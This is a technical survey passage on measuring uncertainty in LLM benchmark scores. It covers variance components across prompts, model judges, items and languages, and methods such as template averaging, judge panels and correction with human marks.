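Suppose a model's answers average 3.8 out of 5 in English and 4.1 in Hindi. To check whether the grader favors one language, the evaluator has people translate the answers in both directions. The English answers score 0.3 points higher in Hindi, and the Hindi answers score 0.5 points lower in English. If translation lowers scores equally in both directions, the grader's bonus for Hindi is (0.3 + 0.5)/2, or 0.4 points, and translation lowers scores by 0.1. Without the bonus, the Hindi average is 3.7, which is 0.1 below the English average. If rewording the English questions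 typically moves the average by 0.15, that difference may be noise.

When a comparison changes the cultural setting, it should also include substitutions within one culture. The adapted GSM8K tests lacked this control. On open-ended tasks, several people from each culture should also grade a sample of the same answers, because a model judge may get the setting wrong whatever the wording.

The experiment also needs enough items to detect the effect. Kumar tested this by adding artificial shifts to the reworded English scores. With about 360 items, the procedure detected a shift of 0.04 in 70% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. Detecting the smaller shift reliably would take about 850 items per language, so a non-significant result on a small test doesn't show that a model treats two languages alike.

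## How much of a score comes from prompts, judges and questions

Most of the studies so far changed one thing at a time, such as the template, the judge or the language. An evaluator with a fixed budget also needs to know how these effects compare in size, because adding a thousand questions hardly helps when most of the noise in a score comes from the judge, and adding a second judge does little when most of it comes from the questions.

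The mark on a school essay depends on the student, the topic and the person marking it. In 1972 Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory, a method for estimating how much each contributes and how far a score would carry over to other, equally acceptable topics and markers. In a benchmark, the student is a system (a model plus the settings and instructions it runs with), the topics are items and the markers are judges.

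### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose every judge marks every system's answer to every item. Each mark is then a sum of effects:

mark = overall average + system + item + judge + system×item + system×judge + item×judge + remainder

The system effect is how good the system is in general, which is what the evaluator wants to know. The item effect is how easy the item is for all systems, and the judge effect is how highly the judge scores all systems. The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. A positive system×judge effect means a judge scores one system's answers higher than other judges do, after allowing for how highly that judge scores in general. For example, the system may write long answers and the judge may give longer answers higher scores.

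When two systems face the same items and judges, some of these effects cancel. A hard item lowers both scores, and so does a strict judge. Only the effects that involve the system can change the gap between them. With n_i items, n_j judges and one run, they give each system's score an error variance of

error = s_si/n_i + s_sj/n_j + (s_sij + s_e)/(n_i × n_j)

Each s is a variance component: s_si for system×item, s_sj for system×judge, s_sij for the three-way interaction and s_e for chance. If s_s is the variance between the systems themselves, then

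reliability = s_s/(s_s + error)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and 0.8 is a common threshold for an acceptable test. The smallest gap between two systems that stands out from the noise is

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error)

The 2 is there because both scores contain error. If the true gap equals the minimum detectable difference, the measured difference will be statistically significant only about half the time. A true gap about 1.4 times as large would be significant 80% of the time.

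Here is an invented case with marks from 0 to 5, where s_s = 0.04, s_sj = 0.01, s_si = 0.30 and s_sij + s_e = 0.30:

| Judges | Items | Error variance | Reliability | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.030 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.012 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 1 | No limit | 0.010 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.008 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.0065 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

Going from 30 items to 300 helps a lot, but with one judge the coefficient cannot exceed 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.80, because the system×judge term doesn't depend on the number of items, n_i. If the only judge favors one system, adding items just measures that bias more precisely. Having two judges score the same 150 items takes 300 judgments, as many as one judge scoring 300 items, and gives a higher coefficient than one judge could reach with any number of items.

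### How high the ceiling is on real benchmarks

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated these components from 350,000 judgments. The main experiment tested 14 models with three prompt configurations each, for a total of 42 systems. The systems answered samples of questions from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard (another set of open-ended requests) and a fourth set built for the study. Nine model judges scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, always using the same general instructions.

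| Benchmark | One-judge ceiling, nine judges | One-judge ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8, nine | Judges needed for 0.8, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 items and three runs. "Nine judges" means the evaluator picks from the full set, which includes a deliberately weak model, an old one and a duplicate of another judge, accessed through a different provider. Leaving those three out raises every ceiling. Anand treats the results for the six current judges as the main ones, since nobody would choose the weak model.

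MT-Bench's ceiling with the six is 0.798, just below the 0.8 threshold, but the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true value could be above or below it. The ceiling also depends on the judge's instructions. On a matched set of systems, items and judges, using MT-Bench's own prompt, scale and reference answers raised it from 0.62 to 0.80.

Results also depend on which systems are compared. On MT-Bench, 56% of the variance between systems came from the prompt configuration rather than the model. Counting only the differences between models as signal lowers the nine-judge ceiling from 0.60 to 0.40. A single judge would put neighbouring models in the top ten, which were about 0.01 points apart on average, in the wrong order 45 to 49% of the time.

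A second dataset gives a similar ceiling for MT-Bench. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the questions and mark all the answers, including their own. It reports that differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance in a model's score when one judge marks it. Because that figure describes a single model's score, it includes general strictness, which cancels when one judge compares two models. Strictness can be separated out using the published averages for each model and judge, and it makes up more than half of the variation between judges. The rest gives an s_sj of about 0.31 on the ten-point scale, against an s_s of about 0.43, so the one-judge ceiling is about 0.58.

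This estimate is rough because it rests on only five models and five judges, and one weak judge strongly affects it. Qwen 2.5 7B gave all five models scores between 7.87 and 8.02 and placed itself in a tie for first, although the full panel ranked it last. When Zhu and colleagues picked one judge at random to do all the scoring, its winner differed from the panel's in 51% of runs. However, the panel's top three models were only 0.14 points apart, so which of them came first was close to random anyway.

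Human judges have a ceiling too. On summaries from 16 systems, Anand found that s_sj was 7 to 13% of s_s for model judges, 34% for experts and 67% for crowd workers. The ceiling with one judge is therefore about 0.9 for model judges, 0.75 for experts and 0.6 for crowd workers.

### Choosing the better answer instead of giving a mark

Pairwise judging avoids disagreements over how to use the scale, so it might raise the ceiling. Anand tested this in a smaller experiment where four judges compared 12 systems against a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 items. The one-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.

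Part of this rise may come from the wide gaps between the systems, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini and won between 10% and 87% of their comparisons, making them easy to rank reliably. But the ceiling stayed above 0.95 when Anand left out the 2023 models, so the question format probably explains much of the rise.

Even with a high ceiling, one judge can miss small differences. With Arena-Hard's full 500 items, the minimum detectable difference was 10.1 percentage points of win rate. Anand attributes this to measuring a small effect on a win-or-lose outcome with a few hundred items, but the paper's variance components suggest that the judge is the main cause. The system×judge variance is 0.0011, and 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011) is 0.092, so the minimum would still be 9.2 points with unlimited items. Adding a second judge lowers it from 10.1 to 7.5 points.

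Pairwise judging also brings back position bias. On average, a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. If every system goes first against the same baseline, the shared part of this advantage cancels. But the advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so some would still gain more than others. With only 24 items, some of that variation must be chance.

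### Detectable differences and published improvements

Anand also collected the headline improvements from a sample of papers that used model judges. The median of 60 improvements on scales that convert to 0 to 5 was 0.28 points. Seventeen of these were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17, and all 17 were smaller than 0.54, the minimum detectable difference with one judge and all 80 items. Another 53 papers reported win rates, with a median improvement of 7 points. Of these win-rate improvements, 70% were below the minimum detectable difference with one judge and 51% were below it with two.

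The improvements may still be real, and the comparison is probably too harsh. The 0.54 comes from the nine-judge set. If the system×judge variance shrinks enough to raise the ceiling to 0.80 and nothing else changes, the 0.54 falls to about 0.39. A few of the larger gains might then exceed it, although the median gain would still be less than half of it.

The formula also treats the two systems as unrelated, but papers often compare a model with a modified version of itself. A judge that scores the original's style highly will probably score the new version's highly too, so that part of the error cancels in the comparison. When both sets of answers came from the same system, and so shared all of this error, Anand found that a typical evaluation reported a false difference only 2.5% of the time.

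Finally, a paper may claim only that a particular judge prefers the new model, and that claim doesn't depend on whether other judges agree. But readers usually take such a result to mean that the new model is better, and most of these gains are too small to assume that they would appear with another judge.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals get worse with more data

Anand's main experiment kept the judges' instructions fixed. Messing proposes a broader approach called total evaluation error, which models the prompt, the judge, the temperature and the items together as sources of error.

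An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for variation between items, so adding items narrows it around the model's score under one template, not its average score across templates. In the example near the start, where templates shift scores by a standard deviation of 2 points, a 95% interval would contain that average about 90% of the time with 200 items but only 23% with 20,000.

Messing tested this on 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches. Three model judges scored each match under five wordings of the instructions, and the average of all 15 combinations was treated as the correct value. Intervals based on one combination did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the correct value only 78% of the time. Intervals that accounted for variation between prompts and judges contained it at least 95% of the time. This was partly to be expected, because these intervals also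 account for judges and prompts outside the 15 combinations, which makes them wider than this test requires.

The human votes are a more independent check. Averaging over the judges and prompts raised agreement with people from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored answers, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked the better answer. The smaller gain for pairwise judging is expected if judges disagree less in that format.

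Averaging also makes a leaderboard harder to exploit. A developer can enter many variants of a model and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena had 27 private Llama 4 variants before that model's launch. Messing estimates that picking the best of 27 variants would add 56 rating points through luck alone with a single judge and prompt, enough to turn an even match into a 58% win rate. Averaging over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt would reduce the gain to 32 points.

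### Which source matters most depends on the test

Messing ran three models on 200 questions from MMLU, which needs no judge, using four prompts. About 80% of the variance in the average score came from the choice of questions, 10.5% from particular models doing better on particular questions, 6.7% from the choice of model and only 2.7% from the prompts.

These shares depend on the number of questions. The full test has about 70 times as many, so individual questions would contribute about a seventieth as much as they do here, and prompts would account for a larger share.

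Messing then simulated different ways to allocate a fixed number of calls. Asking each question three times with the same prompt was the worst, with errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that put the calls where the variance was. Asking each question once was sensible until the 200 questions ran out. After that, repeating them with other prompts eventually cut the error to about half. Someone with all of MMLU to draw on would take much longer to run out of questions.

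On AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, most of the variance in scores came from the judges. Three judges decided whether 141 answers from four models were safe. General differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance, their disagreements over particular answers 16.7%, and their different reactions to the wording of the instructions 12.4%. The wording by itself made up less than 0.5%, because rewording the instructions made some judges stricter and others more lenient, so the average barely changed.

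*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) found something similar with four open judges and more than a million scores. The prompting strategy explained 1.2% of the variance, the judge 8.7% and the interaction between them 5.6%. For example, translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. An evaluator who tested a new prompt on one judge would learn little about its effect on another.

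For agents, the largest neglected source of error may be the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard's uncertainty intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. Of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, 4 have intervals that don't overlap. When Messing also counted differences between harnesses as error, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

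A full accounting would need a term for a judge favouring a particular system, which Messing's model lacks, and a term for the wording of the judge's instructions, which Anand's main model lacks. The first of these terms creates Anand's ceiling.

### What the estimates assume

An evaluator first has to decide which prompts are acceptable. Messing accepts only prompts that keep the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method the same. A fifth MMLU prompt broke this rule because it didn't ask for a letter, and the output limit cut off many of the answers. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Choices like this also help explain why estimates differ so much between studies. Romanou and colleagues, for instance, included questions with half the words misspelled among their prompts when they split the variance into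 an item part and a prompt part.

The next decision is whether to treat the judges as a sample of all competent judges or as the only judges of interest. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the difference with simulated ratings of English learners' writing. Averaging over four prompts and three judges gives a reliability of 0.93 if the result should hold for other judges, and 0.98 if it only has to hold for those three. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which one a report gives.

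Three judges are also too few to say much about judges in general. In the same simulation, the estimated variance in strictness was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Messing's applications also used three judges, so the exact shares deserve little weight, although judges remained the largest source of variation on AILuminate whichever judge was left out.

Related judges make this problem worse because they tend to agree with each other, which can make a panel from one company look more reliable than it is. Anand's six current judges come from only two companies. In a separate test with five open models, Anand found that judges from different families disagreed about 2.2 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale.

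If every judge makes the same mistake, the method counts it as signal. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into all the simulated judges. Reliability was still 0.93 and the correlation with human ratings was 0.88, so neither figure revealed this bias. In Anand's data on the real summaries, using nine judges and 50 items instead of one judge and 10 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with experts (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

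Too few repeated runs can also make prompts look more important than they are. If a judge is run only twice on each prompt, chance differences between runs will look like differences between prompts. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) checked this by giving a judge identical prompts under different labels. The usual calculation still gave a prompt effect of 0.041, while a corrected one that compares separate runs of the same prompt gave −0.005, close to zero. In another test, the correction reversed which of two judges seemed more sensitive to prompts.

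### Has anyone included culture?

There appears to be no published study that estimates culture as a component alongside systems, items, prompts and judges. Several come close, mostly by using language as a stand-in:

| Study | What it separates | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Judges and prompting strategies, with 27 languages in a separate analysis | Competing systems, and language in the same model |
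| Uppadhyay and colleagues | Models, benchmarks and languages | Prompts and judges |
| Lee and colleagues | Items, judges, prompts and the country where the judge's developer is based | Scores of the systems under test |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | Repeated runs, prompts and a "cultural signal" | A direct measure of culture |

The separate analysis by Mehrabi and colleagues shows how misleading a language component can be. Language explained 32.5% of the variance in scores for translations, but only 3.0% when they left out the one dataset of machine translations, whose quality did differ between languages. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) also warns that a language effect in automated sentiment scores may come from the answers or from the scoring software.

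*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. Some models did better or worse in particular languages than expected from their general ability. These differences accounted for 6.9% of the variance on knowledge tests and 9.4% on reasoning tests, or about 5 points of accuracy either way. They are large enough to change the ranking of similar models, but they mix skill in a language with knowledge of the places where people speak it.

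*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared six model judges with Americans and mainland Chinese people who rated pictures of food, clothes and buildings, to see which group the judges were closer to. The picture explained 57% of the variation. Whether the judge came from an American or a Chinese company made a difference of only about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. These results don't show whether culture changes the ranking of the systems the judges mark.

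Nguyen and Ahmad measured cultural signal only as the spread between models. Models can differ for many reasons, including size and training, so a large spread may have nothing to do with culture.

Translation can also change how hard individual items are. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used the answers of about 100 models to estimate the difficulty of the same questions in different languages. In translated versions of GSM8K, the order of difficulty was fairly similar between English and Spanish (a rank correlation of 0.67) but much less so between French and Swahili (0.29). On Global MMLU, the order was more stable for science and medicine than for other subjects. A single language effect applied equally to all items would not capture these shifts.

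A combined model would need to treat the cultural terms differently from the others. A system×culture effect means that a system does better on questions about some places than others, which is useful for users to know and shouldn't count as error. A judge×culture effect, such as the bonus that Zhou and colleagues found for some languages, cancels out when systems answer the same questions in the same languages. A judge who favours one system only in one culture would distort the ranking there, and an evaluator would need several judges in each culture to detect this.

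Scores for different countries are also hard to compare because the questions about Ghana must differ from those about Sweden. If every system scores lower on Ghana, the Ghanaian questions may be harder. Difficulty alone is a less likely explanation when one system leads on Sweden and another on Ghana.

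## Evaluation procedures that make scores more stable

Evaluators can reduce the distortion from a choice such as template wording by averaging scores over many versions of it, so that the effects partly cancel. Averaging doesn't remove an error that always goes in the same direction, so evaluators have to measure that error, usually with human marks, and subtract it.

### Running many templates

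Mizrahi and colleagues propose running each model with many paraphrases of the instruction and choosing a summary to fit the purpose. The average suits a comparison of models, because it doesn't depend on which template someone happened to pick. The maximum suits a developer who is building a product around one fixed prompt and can search for a good one. For a general chatbot, whose users write their own prompts, they combine the two:

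combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a task about rhymes, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum score, 0.74, but their averages were 0.17 and 0.15. Falcon's combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. These averages may be low partly because the scoring script missed correct answers. Evaluators should check answer extraction first, because a template that breaks extraction lowers the average just as a bad one does.

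Luck also inflates the maximum score. If 200 templates are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 2 points, the best one will score about 5.5 points above average. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to confirm their chosen prompt on new items.

A search for the best prompt template can avoid most of the model calls needed to run every template on every item. Mizrahi and colleagues tried every template on 10 items, the best 100 templates on another 10, and the best 10 templates on the rest. With 175 templates and 100 items, this takes 3,550 calls instead of 17,500.

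Evaluators who only want a ranking can probably skip checking the paraphrases by hand. About 10% of the machine-written paraphrases for LMENTRY and 16% for BIG-bench Hard were faulty, but removing them barely changed the rankings (Kendall's tau of 0.95 to 0.99). *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, adopted the same three summaries.

Even a handful of prompt templates makes model rankings much more stable. *The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on questions about tables and presented each table in 35 ways, for example as JSON or HTML, or with the rows shuffled. Using random sets of ten formats instead of one raised the agreement between the resulting model rankings (Kendall's W) by more than 0.35. A little of that increase comes from overlap, because two random sets of ten share about three formats on average.

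They also found that 50 items in two formats each gave rankings about as reliable as 100 items in one format. Both designs use the same number of calls, but the first needs only half as many items with answer keys.

### Choosing how many templates to run

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, turn the number of templates into a calculation:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 1 point with 90% confidence.
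2. List the ways of presenting the items that keep their meaning.
3. Run a reference model on 100 random versions, and find the smallest number of versions whose average usually falls within the tolerance of the average over all 100.
4. Run every model on that many versions and report the spread as well as the average.

The 100 reference runs take most of the compute. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many versions as the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a number found with a small model may also be sufficient for a larger one. This evidence comes from only one pair of models in the same family, and the number needed differed between models and benchmarks.

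The calculation can also give too few versions. As subsets of the 100 versions grow, their average gets closer to the average of all 100 and matches it exactly at 100, however much the scores vary. If scores vary between versions by a standard deviation of 5 points, staying within 1 point of the true average 95% of the time takes about 96 versions, but the procedure would give about 50. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the error is small, since the procedure would give 14 versions instead of 16.

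When Lior and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the models' score ranges across prompt templates often overlapped, and they conclude that there is often no definitive winner. Overlap alone doesn't show that, because one model can lead under every template if all the models' scores rise and fall together. An evaluator should look at the gap between two models under each template.

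Two simpler rules help evaluators choose the number of repeated runs. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot that runs 100 items ten times each. The evaluator then picks enough runs to make the chance variation within items much smaller than the variation between them. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to testing software engineering systems, recommends sampling until the estimate reaches a target precision or the budget runs out. The target should be a width for the interval around the estimate, because evaluators who stop as soon as one model is significantly ahead will report too many wins that are due to chance.

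### Estimating the whole distribution from a few runs

PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues introduced, estimates a model's score under each of 100 or more templates from a small share of the runs. In its simplest form, each template has a number θ for how much it helps, and each item has a number β for how hard it is. The probability that the model answers item j correctly under template i is

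P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j))

If θ is 1, the model has a 62% chance of answering an item correctly when β is 0.5 and a 27% chance when β is 2.

The evaluator runs a small sample of template and item pairs, balanced so that every template and every item appears about equally often. Software fits the θs and βs to the results in a few seconds. The estimated score for a template is then

(right answers observed + predicted probabilities for the items not run) / J

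With 200 runs and 100 templates, each template is tested on only two items. Its plain average could only be 0, 50 or 100%, but the fitted model also uses how hard those two items were under other templates. More advanced versions use the text of the templates, so that results from one template affect the estimates for similar ones.

For an MMLU subject, 200 runs, or about 0.9% of all combinations of prompt and question, were enough to estimate the median score accurately, but estimating the 5% and 95% quantiles took more. Maia Polo and colleagues say that good estimates usually take as much computation as two to four ordinary evaluations.

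Hua and colleagues' GPQA results contradict the simple version's assumption that a good template helps on every item. This problem should affect the median less than the extremes. The method covers only the templates in the pool, so it can't correct for a badly chosen pool.

Testing many prompt templates mattered less for full MMLU scores than expected. Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first among 15 open models with every template. Within single subjects, most models' scores ranged over about 10 points across templates, but much of that could be chance. If results differ between two templates on 16% of the questions, as they did for Gemma-2 on GPQA, random changes alone would produce a range of about 9 points over 100 templates in an average-sized subject.

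PromptEval also works when the wording of a judge's instructions varies. In a test with GPT-4o mini as judge and 100 wordings of its instructions, PromptEval used about 2% of the possible verdicts and estimated the distribution of four models' scores much better than plain averaging did. The models were similar in ability, and their ranking changed under 36% of the wordings.

### A random template for each item

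Drawing a new template for every item is the way to average over templates that takes the least compute. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomise the worked examples, instruction, layout and option labels separately for each item, then repeat the test a few times and average the scores.

In the earlier example, the choice of a single template shifts a model's score with a standard deviation of 2 points, regardless of the number of items. If each of 200 items has its own template, the shifts mostly cancel and the standard deviation falls to 2/√200, or 0.14 points, with no extra model calls. Drawing from a pool of ten templates gives a good estimate of the average over those ten, but as an estimate of the average over all reasonable templates, it has a standard error of about 2/√10, or 0.6 points.

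Li and colleagues' method needed about three runs to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 2 points, compared with about 6.5 for the usual method. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomising, because their method also varied several features of the prompt while the usual method varied only one. In a fairer test, with the same features either fixed or randomised, randomising lowered a measure of how often two models appear in the wrong order. The reduction was 12 to 32%, depending on the benchmark.

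Each template gets only a few items, so this method is a poor way to find the best prompt. It is suited to comparing models, and the evaluator should use the same draw for every model so that the comparison stays matched on each item.

### Swapping the order, controlling for length and adding references

For pairwise judging, an evaluator can ask for each verdict twice, with the answers in both orders, and split the win if the verdict changes. If coming first adds b to a model's win rate w and coming second subtracts b, the average is

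((w + b) + (w − b)) / 2 = w

This method works even when b differs between models, as Anand found it does. It doubles the number of judge calls and doesn't make the judge more accurate, since the pairs it can't decide become ties. Choosing the order at random for each item needs no extra calls and removes the bias on average, but leaves more noise.

Length control estimates how much of a win rate comes from longer answers. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is 0.41 in log-odds, and 0.20 of that is due to length according to a statistical fit. Subtracting the 0.20 leaves 0.21, or a win rate of 55%. The adjustment doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding, so it may penalise a model for being thorough.

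Reference answers help most when the judge would otherwise have to solve the problem itself, as Zheng and colleagues found for mathematics. Someone has to write the references and make sure they are correct. They are less useful for tasks with many good answers, because a judge may mark down an answer just for differing from the reference.

### Panels of judges

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports guidance from Google that includes running at least two models on the same output and giving separate judges one criterion each. Google suggests that comparing the judges' scores can reveal problems without immediate human review, but this won't catch errors the judges share.

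If each judge's error has a standard deviation σ and any two judges' errors have a correlation ρ, the error in the average of m judges has a variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

With σ at 4 points, the remaining standard deviation is:

| Judges | Unrelated errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

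A panel of three judges with unrelated errors does better than a panel of any size whose judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. If all the judges overrate confident answers by the same amount, the panel overrates them by that amount too.

A large panel can even do worse than its best member. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, compared ten judges with human ratings of whether answers stuck to the documents they were based on. (This is a different Li from the one behind the random templates.) These are the values of Kendall's tau with the human ratings:

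| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| All ten, weighted by regression on human ratings | 0.65 |
| Best judges chosen separately for each answer | 0.68 |

The pool ranged from Gemini 2.5 Pro to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, so weak judges probably pulled the average down. The best single judge also changed with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best at judging whether summaries were faithful but among the worst at judging whether they were complete.

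The last method in the table trains a small model for each judge to predict from features of the text, such as its length, when that judge will agree with people. It needs human ratings for training, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subjects. The three judges examined more closely all did worse on longer answers, and so did the panel.

### Averaging over the judge's instructions

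Subasic and colleagues kept one judge and combined its verdicts under five wordings of its instructions. The table shows the correlation with human scores on three datasets:

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording only | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Average of five | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Verdict that more than half agree on, other items dropped | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
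| Same, but averaging the other items | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend the third method, but it has an unfair advantage because it drops items on which the judge was inconsistent, and those are probably the hard ones. On rating scales, only 59% of items had a majority verdict. When the dropped items are included, the plain average does better on two of the three datasets. The gain from averaging may also come from asking five times rather than from varying the wording, since the study didn't include a comparison with five runs of one wording.

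To reduce the number of calls, they trained a classifier to predict whether the first verdict will match the majority. If it predicts a match, the evaluator stops. Otherwise, the evaluator runs the other wordings. They report that this cuts calls per item from five to about two and reproduces 86% of the decisions from full averaging.

The saving looks too high for rating scales because the calculation assumes that 69% of all items stop after one call, when 69% is the share of *stable* items that the classifier recognises. The first verdict matched the majority on only 44% of rating-scale items, and with that share the average is about three calls. The classifier also needed about 370,000 training examples, so most evaluators would do better to draw a random wording for each item.

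### Correcting the judge with human marks

A judge that marks answers right or wrong makes two kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people and the judge have both marked. The observed pass rate is

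observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, a model that is right 50% of the time scores 0.45 + 0.10, or 55%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 0.54 + 0.08, or 62%. Both scores are too high, and the gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 7. The correction recovers the true values, (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 50% and (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 60%.

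The formula also divides the noise by 0.7, which increases it, and the divisor approaches zero as the judge's accuracy approaches chance. It assumes that the human marks are correct, which is doubtful on tasks where people often disagree.

The correction can reverse a ranking if the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose model A is right 55% of the time and model B 50%, but B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity on B is only 0.7. The judge scores A at 58.5% and B at 60%. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 55% for A and 57% for B, so B still leads. Correcting B's score with its own error rates gives its true accuracy of 50%, which puts A ahead.

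*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against sharing a calibration set between models by default. It recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and a combined measure of judge quality, along with how much that measure differs between the models. Equal values of the usual combined measure, sensitivity + specificity − 1, aren't enough to justify sharing. For example, a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 on one model, and 0.8 and 0.9 on another, has the same combined quality on both. But if each model is right half the time, they would appear to score 55% and 45%.

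Prediction-powered inference uses the same kind of labels more directly. The evaluator takes the judge's pass rate on all the answers and adds the average difference between human and judge marks on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate on labelled answers)

Suppose the judge passes 62% of 1,000 answers. On a random 200 of them, the judge passes 63% and people pass 60%. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 3 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 answers is 59%. This correction needs a random sample of each model's own answers, so it isn't biased when the judge's error rate differs between models.

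It is also more precise here. For a model that is right 60% of the time and the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.8, these are the standard errors with 1,000 judged answers and human marks on a random 200:

| Method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Human marks only | 3.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 3.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.8 |

The formula offers no improvement over ignoring the judge. It is more useful when an evaluator can reuse labels from elsewhere and has good reason to think the error rates still apply. Even with prediction-powered inference and unlimited verdicts from this judge, 200 human marks would provide only about as much information as 340 human marks alone.

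### Procedures for culture

Separate scores for culturally sensitive and agnostic items make a ranking easier to interpret but not more stable, because each part has fewer items.

The evidence for using local authors is only suggestive, because CMMLU may match people's judgements more closely because of its choice of subjects rather than its authors. Local reviewers find many translation mistakes, but fixing them seems to affect scores more than rankings.

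Checking the grader in each language has the best measured benefit, since Zhou and colleagues' correction closed more than half of the gap in pass rates. Human marks allow a more direct correction because they can be used to estimate the judge's error rates in each language. For example, a judge might pass 90% of correct answers in both English and Hindi (its sensitivity) but reject 80% of wrong answers in English and only 60% in Hindi (its specificity). A model that is right half the time would then appear to score 55% in English and 65% in Hindi. An evaluator who marks 200 answers in each of ten languages needs 2,000 human marks for every model, from people who know each language well.

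### A protocol for a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare two models on open-ended questions that a judge can mark as pass or fail, and can use at most 5,000 model calls and 400 human marks.

| Step | Model calls | Human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Try 10 templates on 50 questions with a cheap model, and judge the answers | 1,000 | 0 |
| Have both models answer 1,000 questions, with a random template for each question | 2,000 | 0 |
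| Have one judge mark every answer, with a random wording of its instructions for each question | 2,000 | 0 |
| Have people mark both models' answers to a random 200 of the questions | 0 | 400 |

A score from 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, so the pilot can only catch large failures. These failures matter most, as the collapse on ARC-Challenge showed, and reading a few dozen failed answers is usually enough to find the cause.

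Good evidence supports using random templates, and they add no expense. The same reasoning supports random wordings for the judge's prompt, though the direct evidence comes from averaging five wordings per item. The tested model and the judge each run only once per item because, in Messing's simulations, adding new questions worked better than repeating old ones until the new questions ran out.

One judge is enough here because the human marks correct its errors on each model separately. Without human marks, the evaluator should have two judges from different companies mark each answer. Anand's results support that choice, but any errors the two judges share would remain.

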